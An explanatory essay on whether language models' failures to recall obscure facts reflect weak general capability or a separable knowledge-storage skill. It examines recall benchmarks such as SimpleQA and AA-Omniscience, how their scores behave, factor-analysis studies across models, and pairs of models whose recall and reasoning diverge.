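# Factual recall failures in language models: evidence about general capability or about a separable skill?

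## What is a factual recall failure, and what could it be evidence of?

A factual recall failure occurs when a language model, working without a search engine or any supplied document, does not produce a fact that someone asks it for. The model may confidently give a wrong answer, or it may reply that it does not know. Such failures are common when the fact is obscure, such as the birth date of a minor painter, the county at issue in an old court case, or the release of a software library that introduced some option. It is not obvious that these failures are evidence about a model's other abilities, since a model that cannot name the county may still write a working program or prove a theorem. People often cite them as evidence of how capable models are in general, an easy inference to make because well-read people are often capable in other ways too.

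### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. It does this using its weights, which are numbers, usually billions or more. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text from the web, books and other sources, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

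A language model learns facts during training because they help it predict text. Reports on the 2022 men's football World Cup contain many sentences that mention the Netherlands, Argentina and a late goal shortly before the name Wout Weghorst, and weights that make "Weghorst" more probable in that setting reduce the training error. After enough such sentences, the model can complete the pattern when a user phrases it as a question. Facts that training leaves in the weights, also called parameters, are the model's parametric knowledge. The model has no separate record for Weghorst, as a database would. Weights that help produce his name also help produce grammar, code and arithmetic, so simply inspecting the weights cannot settle whether recall is a separate faculty.

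Few training updates reinforce a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in training text, so the model may not retain it in a usable form. If asked when a small museum was founded, the model still computes a next token, and the likely tokens are years, whereas a database with no entry for the museum would return nothing. The model therefore gives a plausible year unless later training has made "I don't know" a likely reply.

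A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its weights alone, and closed-book recall is the ability to answer such questions. In open-book answering, the relevant text is in the prompt or the model finds it by search.

A model can fail a closed-book question for several reasons. The fact may have been missing from the training text or too rare in it. The model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it when the question is worded a particular way. It may assign the right answer the highest probability but abstain because its developer trained it to be cautious. Or it may answer correctly and be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. These causes have very different implications for general capability, but a single percentage mixes them together. How much it mixes them depends on how the test's designers chose the questions and graded the answers.

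### Three tests of recall

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented the test on which much later work builds, though the test is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write short questions, each with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. One asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Weghorst). A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The final set has 4,326 questions. A third person answered a random sample of 1,000 and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the mismatches, traced half of them to faults in the questions, and estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%.

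Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's own models, had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o scored under 40%. Because the questions were selected this way, that score doesn't measure the share of the world's facts that GPT-4o had stored, or the share of ordinary users' questions it would have answered correctly. The two later tests also select for difficulty, so a score on any of these tests means little by itself. Differences between models on the same questions mean more, although the models used to select the questions start at some disadvantage.

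SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and its faults became clear. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the questions asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities and that a third of all questions wanted a date as the answer. The team, at Google, cut the set down to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source, near-duplicates, questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, surplus questions of the commonest types, and questions on which sources conflicted. Then they discarded some of the remainder that leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for improvement. A typical survivor reads: "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" (The University of Massachusetts Amherst.)

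An automatic classifier marked only 3.7% of the 1,000 questions as needing reasoning, such as working out the difference between two dates, and 7.3% as needing more than one step. The test is therefore close to a pure test of recall. If scores on it correlate with reasoning ability, very little of that correlation can be explained by the questions themselves requiring reasoning.

Haas and colleagues also fixed the grading. Under the old rules, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 counted as wrong because the key had 2,111,578. Accepting a range for numeric answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model. (These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.) So a gap of a point or two between models means little unless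 the same grader scored both.

The third test, *AA-Omniscience*, covers professional knowledge instead of trivia. Jackson, Keating and colleagues published it in November 2025 for Artificial Analysis, which runs independent tests of AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard, and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For instance, it rewrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

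One item asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the answers using four grades, one more than in SimpleQA. It marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct because it is not precise enough, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure as not attempted.

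Jackson and colleagues concede that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on American and British sources, and that because GPT-5 wrote them, their phrasing could be more familiar to related models and so favour them. Old training data should have little effect on the results, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became available in 2025.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this version with AA-Omniscience 1.1, which covers the same 42 topics but has only 3,000 questions. According to its published methodology, the company removed questions that strong models now answer routinely, withdrew the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

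### What the scores count

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero. It runs from −100 to 100.

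The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Readers misunderstand this measure most often, because its denominator leaves out the correct answers. A model with 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, since it answered all 5 of those questions wrongly instead of abstaining.

Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Each answers the same 100 questions, and neither gives a partial answer.

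| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 45 | 15 | 40% | 75% | −5 |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 30% | 20% | +16 |

Model A misses 60 questions and answers 45 of those wrongly, or 75%. Model B misses 70 and answers 14 of those wrongly, or 20%. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives −5 for A and +16 for B. A is ten points ahead on accuracy, but B is ahead on the other two measures. A reader of this table would pick A as the model that has stored more facts, but would pick B if they had to rely on the answers.

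Even the first of those choices is unreliable. Suppose a tester tells Model B to guess whenever it is unsure, and 12 of its 56 abstentions become correct answers and 44 become wrong ones. B then has 42 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. With the same weights, its accuracy is now 42%, above A's, its hallucination rate is 100% and its net score is −16. Accuracy depends on both what a model has stored and how willing it is to answer when unsure, and instructions can change that willingness.

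A model's willingness to answer affects its accuracy score on real tests. The research group Epoch AI runs Google's test itself, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a change it made to its procedure on August 27, 2026. When Epoch posed the questions without further instructions, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so comparing their accuracy largely meant comparing how often they were willing to answer. Epoch now adds a short instruction ("This is a guessing game, not a test") that asks for a single best guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models it re-tested. The AA-Omniscience prompt instead tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so two accuracy figures for the same model can come from opposite instructions.

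Haas and colleagues' results give an example from before Epoch's change. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of all questions correctly, against 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them. On the questions each attempted, their accuracy was similar, at 54.1% for Opus 4 and 55.9% for Gemini. This second comparison is biased in Opus 4's favor, since a model that skips questions will tend to answer the easier ones. Still, 19.2% very probably understates how many of the answers Opus 4 had stored.

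Accuracy when models are told to guess is the best of these measures for studying whether stored knowledge reflects general capability. The net score also depends on how readily a model abstains when it should. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

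### The best scores so far

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 68%. By November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. The best figure is now presumably a little above 68%.

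The 39% and the 68% are not on the same scale. Version 1.1 dropped saturated questions, and most models' net scores fell when they moved to it, even though the models had not changed. A fairer comparison uses the 67.2% that Artificial Analysis (2026) measured for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older version in September 2026, before the switch. That would mean a gain of about 28 points in ten months. This comparison is also imperfect, because an August update by Artificial Analysis (2026) to AA-Omniscience and other tests made grading more robust, which raised scores slightly across the group.

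Anthropic's service passes some requests for Claude Fable to another of its models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of AA-Omniscience questions in place of the original Claude Fable 5. The entry for Fable 5.1 carries a similar label. Strictly, then, the top score on these leaderboards belongs to a product that uses more than one model.

The reversal between Models A and B also occurs at the top of this leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score, 54 to 46. Fable's 68% accuracy and net score of 46 imply that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply an accuracy of about 59% and only 4 or 5 wrong answers in every hundred. By these figures, Fable gave more correct answers and Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones, so either could be called "the most knowledgeable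 model", depending on the measure.

Over the same months the leading models also became much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. We would expect this if recall and reasoning both reflected one underlying ability, but also if the companies had worked on the two separately and improved both.

### Two readings of a failure

On the first reading, recall reflects general capability, meaning whatever makes a model do well or badly across many different tasks. This is plausible because the same training process produces recall and reasoning in the same weights, and a model that learns more from each page should pick up more rare facts and more general patterns. To answer even a simple question, a model also has to parse it and tell the right David Hibbett from other people with similar names. Knowledge also helps with other tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored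 knowledge is often a prerequisite for using tools well, since a model has to understand the context of a request and the acronyms in it before it can search efficiently. If all this is right, a model that often fails on obscure facts is probably weaker at other tasks too.

The rival view is that recall of obscure facts depends mostly on storage, which is a separate skill. A model can't work out Hibbett's university by reasoning, so it can recall the answer only if training left a trace of it. It can, however, build a proof or a program from rules and techniques that appear many times in training text. A developer might even prefer a model that stores fewer facts and uses its capacity for other things, and leave the museum's founding year to a search engine. On this view, a recall failure shows little more than that one fact is missing.

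Sensible versions of both views allow exceptions. The general-capability view is a claim about averages over many questions and models, so it doesn't imply that every missed birth date is a sign of weak reasoning. The storage view accepts that reasoning requires some knowledge, since a model that didn't know what a prime number is could prove nothing about primes. The disagreement is about long-tail facts, and how much an observer who knows nothing else about a model can infer from their absence.

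### Four senses of "separable"

Part of the disagreement is verbal. "Separable" can mean at least four things here, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

"Separable" may mean that models with high recall scores do not reliably score high on other abilities. One could test this by ranking a few dozen models by recall accuracy, ranking them again by reasoning or agentic ability (success at multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools and acts on the results), and comparing the rankings. If recall reflects general capability, the rankings should agree closely, and one statistical dimension, a general factor, should account for most of the variation that the scores share. If recall is a separate skill, the rankings should agree only loosely, or agree less when the models compared are of similar size. Correlations can mislead here, because a company with a lot of money can build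 a large model that stores many facts and also pay for extensive training in reasoning, so the scores will rise together whether or not the abilities are related. Some measures of capability also include recall. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience accuracy as 10% of its Intelligence Index, its composite measure of capability, and the rate of avoiding hallucination as another 5%, so anyone who correlates recall with the current index is partly correlating recall with itself.

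Another claim is that recall and reasoning respond differently to model size and training data, even if their scores usually rise together. Researchers can test this by changing one factor at a time, either adding weights while keeping the training text the same or adding mentions of a fact while keeping the model size the same. Under the general-capability view, a change that helps recall should help reasoning to a similar degree. Under the separable-skill view, recall should depend heavily on the number of weights and on how often each fact occurs, while reasoning should depend more on other things, such as the kind of training. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its small models GPT-4o mini and o1-mini answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than their larger counterparts, and explained that smaller models typically have less knowledge of the world. This matches the separable-skill prediction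 about recall, but confirming the full pattern would also require measuring how much reasoning ability the small models had lost.

Separability can also mean that one ability can be damaged without the other. Researchers can test this by weakening recall, either by altering the weights or by withholding facts during training, and then checking whether reasoning suffers. Reasoning should also drop if both draw on one general capability, but stay the same if recall is a separate skill. This test avoids confounding by company resources, because it compares a model with an altered copy of itself or a near twin. However, recall may drop alone simply because rare facts are the most fragile thing in the network and any disturbance damages them first. The case for two separate abilities would be much stronger if another intervention reduced reasoning and left recall intact.

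Finally, people sometimes call recall separable because it can be supplied from outside, through a search engine or a document in the prompt. If recall is a separable skill, models with poor recall should catch up once they are given the text, whereas if it reflects general capability, much of the gap should remain because the same models will search badly and misread what they find. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models have tools. This fits the first prediction, but a test can hardly show a gap when every model scores near the maximum. This is also the least demanding of the four senses, because an ability that can be supplied from outside may still be related to general capability. Few people would conclude from the existence of calculators that skill at arithmetic is unrelated to skill at mathematics.

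Recall could be a fairly good guide to which of two unfamiliar models is more capable, even if a developer could remove it without harming a model's other abilities. Height and weight, for example, are correlated across a population, but dieting changes only weight. The correlation between recall and capability would be enough for a rough ranking, but not to show that a model with poor recall must also reason poorly, which is what people usually want to argue when they point to a missed fact.

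## Do models that recall more facts also reason and act better?

Across a wide range of models, those that recall more facts usually reason and act better too. Models that score well on knowledge tests also tend to score well on mathematics and programming, and statistical studies repeatedly find a single factor that explains much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. But most of these studies used multiple-choice exams, which are a poor measure of closed-book recall of obscure facts. Some of the correlation also comes from large, recent models outperforming small, old ones at nearly everything.

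### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI ranked models on each of 15 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. The average was 0.73, where 1 means that the models are in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for recall. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. (Epoch gives these two figures reversed elsewhere in its write-up, but it also says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only the order given here.) A model that does well in mathematics contests will therefore probably do well at coding.

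Principal component analysis (PCA) extends the comparison to all the benchmarks at once. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component would account for all the variance, or total spread of the scores, if every benchmark measured the same thing, and every component would account for an equal share if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

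If two benchmarks are on a common scale and their scores correlate at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 50% when r is 0 and 90% when r is 0.8. With k benchmarks that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. This share falls toward r as k grows, so 60% implies a stronger correlation among forty benchmarks than among five.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into one score per model. For the PCA, Epoch kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are. The first component, which Epoch calls general capability, accounted for about half the variance.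 Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so a model scores high on it by doing fairly well at everything.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch's researcher couldn't name it until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

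Epoch describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would account for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take unrelated work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

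These two worlds closely match the two readings of a recall failure. In a deep world, a model that recalls few facts is probably weak in general. In a contingent world, its developer may just have put less effort into whatever improves recall.

However, Epoch's result is only indirect evidence about recall, because none of the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component's weight is a closed-book recall test. The closest is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, which requires both knowledge and reasoning. The 2023 cut-off also excluded TriviaQA, a trivia test from 2017. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 59 benchmarks, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified, so the current index partly measures recall.

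Epoch suggests telling the two possibilities apart by finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. A test of rare facts is a reasonable candidate, and contamination seems to be a minor problem for at least one such test, AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 and found that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

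### Why knowledge and reasoning go together in people

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and verbal skill. A puzzle about the next letter in a sequence mainly measures fluid intelligence, and a vocabulary test mainly measures crystallised intelligence.

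Cattell explained the correlation by proposing that people with higher fluid ability learn more from the same lessons and books, and so build up more knowledge over the years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews several other theories that don't assume a single cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. Later researchers proposed that abilities help one another to grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In these theories, the general factor is a useful summary of the scores but need not correspond to a single capacity in the brain.

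The two abilities could be separable even though they are correlated. As people age, for example, their performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems tends to decline well before their vocabulary does.

Cattell's investment theory doesn't carry over easily to language models. A model picks up most of its facts during its initial training on text, and developers now add much of its skill at long reasoning afterwards, so strong reasoning can hardly be what led it to learn the facts. Thomson's theory is a better fit, because recall and reasoning share the same weights, and because both require the model to understand the question. A developer's budget can also raise both at once, which has no close counterpart in people. (Using human test norms to grade models causes further problems, but they don't affect the correlations themselves.)

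### What the factor studies found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac applied the psychologists' methods to open models. They started with 3,862 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of specific fields. They built nine of the tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

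All the tests correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac then used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates the variance tests share from the variance specific to each. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower factors, one for each ability, but found only one. The knowledge and reading tests shared this factor, which was much weaker than the general factor.

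Ilić and Gignac's three knowledge scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Two short sets of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU correlated with GSM8K at only 0.62. A model's answers about law, health or marketing therefore predicted its word-problem score better than its answers to other elementary mathematics questions did. The short sets have about 50 questions or fewer, so their scores are noisier and the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, one would not expect this pattern if knowledge and reasoning were unrelated.

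But these knowledge tests differ greatly from AA-Omniscience. In a multiple-choice exam, a model only has to recognise the right answer, and the facts in a marketing exam appear far more often in training text than facts such as David Hibbett's university. The models were also small, with a median of about 7 billion weights, and some were very weak.

Ilić and Gignac found that the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but at only 0.11 with the knowledge-and-reading factor. The low second correlation can't rule out the storage view's claim that larger models store more, because the narrower factor doesn't measure how much a model knows. It contains only what remains after the general factor has accounted for most of the differences in knowledge.

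More recent studies with other samples also find a few dimensions at most. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores well. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 models on 44 tasks and found that a small number of skill-like factors captured most of the structure.

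These samples contain less information than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) calculated that their 1,000 open models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Fifty combinations are enough to establish a strong correlation, but too few to be confident about a subtle difference between two abilities.

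Paquin and Jain conclude that the overall score on MMLU, which many studies rely on, mainly measures factual retrieval, partly because 78% of its questions are outside science and mathematics. If they are right, Ilić and Gignac's general factor is partly a knowledge factor, because nine of its 12 tests come from MMLU.

Their figures suggest the difference is fairly small, though. They estimated each model's ability separately on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and on the rest, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965. The analysis ruled out a correlation of exactly 1, but a model's result on one set still predicts its result on the other almost perfectly. The two sets also don't separate reasoning from recall well. College biology counts as science but requires a lot of memorised fact, while formal logic, which depends on reasoning, is in the other set. The study gives good evidence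 that the exam doesn't measure one perfectly uniform ability, but weaker evidence that recall is the part that differs.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge by itself. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, analysed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, which it calls safety and general reasoning. One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, asks about dangerous facts in biology, chemistry and computer security, and counts a model as safer if it fails to supply them. WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Because the scoring is reversed, models with more hazardous knowledge were generally better at reasoning. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a weaker correlation with general reasoning, at 0.70.

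That result is weaker evidence against the separable-skill view than Ai2's name for the dimension suggests. The benchmark most closely tied to the dimension, at 0.97, is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that still tests plenty of academic knowledge. The dimension is therefore at least partly a measure of knowledge, and we would expect scores on a test of dangerous knowledge to track it. Ai2 also notes that other benchmarks might have produced other dimensions. The set included so few pure recall tests that a separate recall dimension had little chance to appear.

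The same mixture appears in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. The lab fitted four abilities to a large collection of benchmark scores and named each after the tests that depended on it most. The axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning included both WMDP and FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Agentic capabilities and abstract puzzles had separate axes. Knowledge was therefore grouped with scientific reasoning, and both were partly distinct from the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks had scores, and the lab had to add assumptions about which models and people were better than others before its calculations produced a single set of axes.

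Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests that a second factor is emerging in models' test scores, one that separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". Across 19 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. On four of these tests, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 on, when the first reasoning models appeared.

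The suggestion is plausible, but his data provide little support for it. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a second factor. His recall group consists of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, but GSM8K's school word problems and HumanEval's programming exercises don't test recall.

Krakauer also removes the first component from the five-test data and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But the average is close to what arithmetic alone would produce. When all five tests have nearly equal weight in the first component, removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The remainders must add up to about zero for each model, so a model above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. For five tests of equal spread, this forces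 an average correlation of −0.25. Individual pairs differ from that average and may mean something, but the overall negative pattern doesn't show that models trade recall for reasoning.

### Does intelligence fail to predict knowledge?

Unlike these studies, the one by Jackson and colleagues used a real test of closed-book recall, AA-Omniscience. They compared its results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use. They came to the opposite conclusion, that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict strong embedded knowledge or a low hallucination rate.

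Their evidence supports the claim about hallucination much better than the claim about knowledge. They compared the Index with the net score, which combines knowledge with how readily a model abstains. They name two models, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, that did well on the Index but poorly on the net score, and attribute this to high hallucination rates. Their opposite example is Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a high net score. But they place it among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability, so it did well mostly because it guessed less.

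The net score can rank a model below one that recalls far fewer facts. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% and scored about −6. A plot of intelligence against the net score would show the more capable model doing worse, even though it gave more than twice as many correct answers.

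A better test would correlate accuracy alone with an index that excludes AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard again plots the net score against the Intelligence Index, without giving a correlation coefficient. The Index now includes AA-Omniscience results, so even a strong relationship in that plot would partly reflect this overlap.

In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on AA-Omniscience accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the whole Index and on the hardest part of CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on several tests of practical ability, which included carrying out scientific research workflows as an agent (Terminal-Bench-Science), building interactive 3D scenes, and controlling simulated robots. The model that recalls the most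 facts therefore isn't the best at everything, but the two best at recall are also strong at nearly everything else. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results don't suggest that recall has become separate from general capability.

HLE-Diamond could allow a much cleaner comparison, because half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. It is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test across many disciplines. With separate scores for the two halves, one could correlate knowledge with reasoning across models using the same exam and grader, and check whether AA-Omniscience accuracy correlates more strongly with the knowledge score than with the reasoning score. A combined score can't be used this way, because models strong on different halves could get the same total.

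### Models that come apart

Recall and reasoning can diverge between two models, even when they correlate across models in general. The clearest example is from early 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, and then GPT-4.5, a large model without such training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, more training on text gives models a more accurate picture of the world, while training in step-by-step reasoning lets them solve harder problems in science, mathematics and logic. In its announcement of GPT-4.5, OpenAI called these "two axes of intelligence".

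GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, according to DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, a profile of the model. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*, a comparison of published scores, lists this as the best recall result of any OpenAI model at the time. But on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, against 87.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a figure that OpenAI repeated in later results. GPT-4.5 also trailed o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. DeepBenchmark reports scores of 38.0% for GPT-4.5 and 61.0% for o3-mini.

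So a model can be better at recall and far worse at mathematics and programming. This pair of models is inconsistent with a strong version of the deep world, in which developers can only raise or lower one ability. In early 2025, choosing between the two by their SimpleQA scores would have meant picking the worse model for competition problems.

By contrast, whatever OpenAI did to make GPT-4.5 a better model of text than its predecessor, GPT-4o, improved recall and reasoning together. GPT-4.5 gained 24 points on SimpleQA. Its scores also rose from 9.3% to 36.7% on the AIME and from 53.6% to 71.4% on GPQA, without special training in long reasoning. Reasoning training then seems to have added a great deal of mathematical ability in a different way. Neither of Epoch's two worlds fits both comparisons well, but a mixture fits them better.

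GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are the obvious candidates for a similar pair among current models, since OpenAI released them together and charges four times as much per token for Astra. Astra ranked second on AA-Omniscience accuracy, so Sol had lower recall. Yet Sol scored 78 on Artificial Analysis' test of simulated robot control, against Astra's 79, as we would expect if an agent could do the task without some of the facts Astra recalls. But the robotics test is becoming too easy for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes a small gap less informative, and Sol scored about 5 points lower than Astra on the Intelligence Index.

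Comparing Gemini 4 Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5 is more revealing, because their overall scores are almost equal but their recall scores differ. The figures for Opus 5.5 are approximate, because its accuracy score and net score come from neighbouring settings for how long the model reasons. The last row shows the Index with the two AA-Omniscience components removed and the rest rescaled, assuming those two components enter the Index as plain percentages.

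| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on AA-Omniscience | about 59% | about 66% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 18% |
| Neither correct nor wrong (mostly abstentions) | about 37% | about 16% |
| Intelligence Index | 60 | 59 |
| Index without AA-Omniscience | about 58.5 | about 59 |

The two models appear to have the same general ability, and Opus scores 7 points higher on recall, but Carbon declines many more questions. If Carbon had declined as few as Opus, it would have answered another 21% of the questions, and getting a third of those right would have closed the gap. That is a fairly high success rate for questions a model chose to decline, so Opus probably has somewhat more facts stored, but part of the gap almost certainly comes from Opus guessing more often.

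Picking pairs of models with equal Index scores will turn up apparent trade-offs even when recall and reasoning are strongly related. If two models have the same total score and one is better at recall, the other must be better at some other part of the Index. Such pairs prove that a difference is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Release date, narrow ranges and size

A correlation across models also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch gives the example of METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. The models tested on it range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. The later model would score higher on almost any benchmark, because it was built with far more computing power, data and research. Including both therefore raises the correlation without showing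 that the benchmarks measure related abilities.

Krakauer estimated how much of the correlation comes from general progress over time. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of his five tests. He then removed the trend, leaving only how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%. MMLU, the most knowledge-heavy of the five tests, still correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 with each of the others. So general progress inflates the correlation but doesn't fully explain it, at least in this small sample of well-known models.

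Looking only at the best models causes the opposite problem. If all the models in a comparison are about equally good at reasoning, small quirks and measurement errors make up more of the differences between them, and the correlation with recall shrinks. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose recall and reasoning correlate at r = 0.7 across all models, and we keep only a group whose reasoning scores have a fraction u of the original spread. Under the usual assumption of a linear relationship with even scatter, the correlation in that group will be

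r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The correlation falls to 0.44 with half the original spread and to 0.31 with a third. The relationship between the two abilities is the same throughout, and only the selection of models has changed. So neither a weak correlation among the ten best models nor a strong one across six years of models is good evidence about whether recall is a separate skill.

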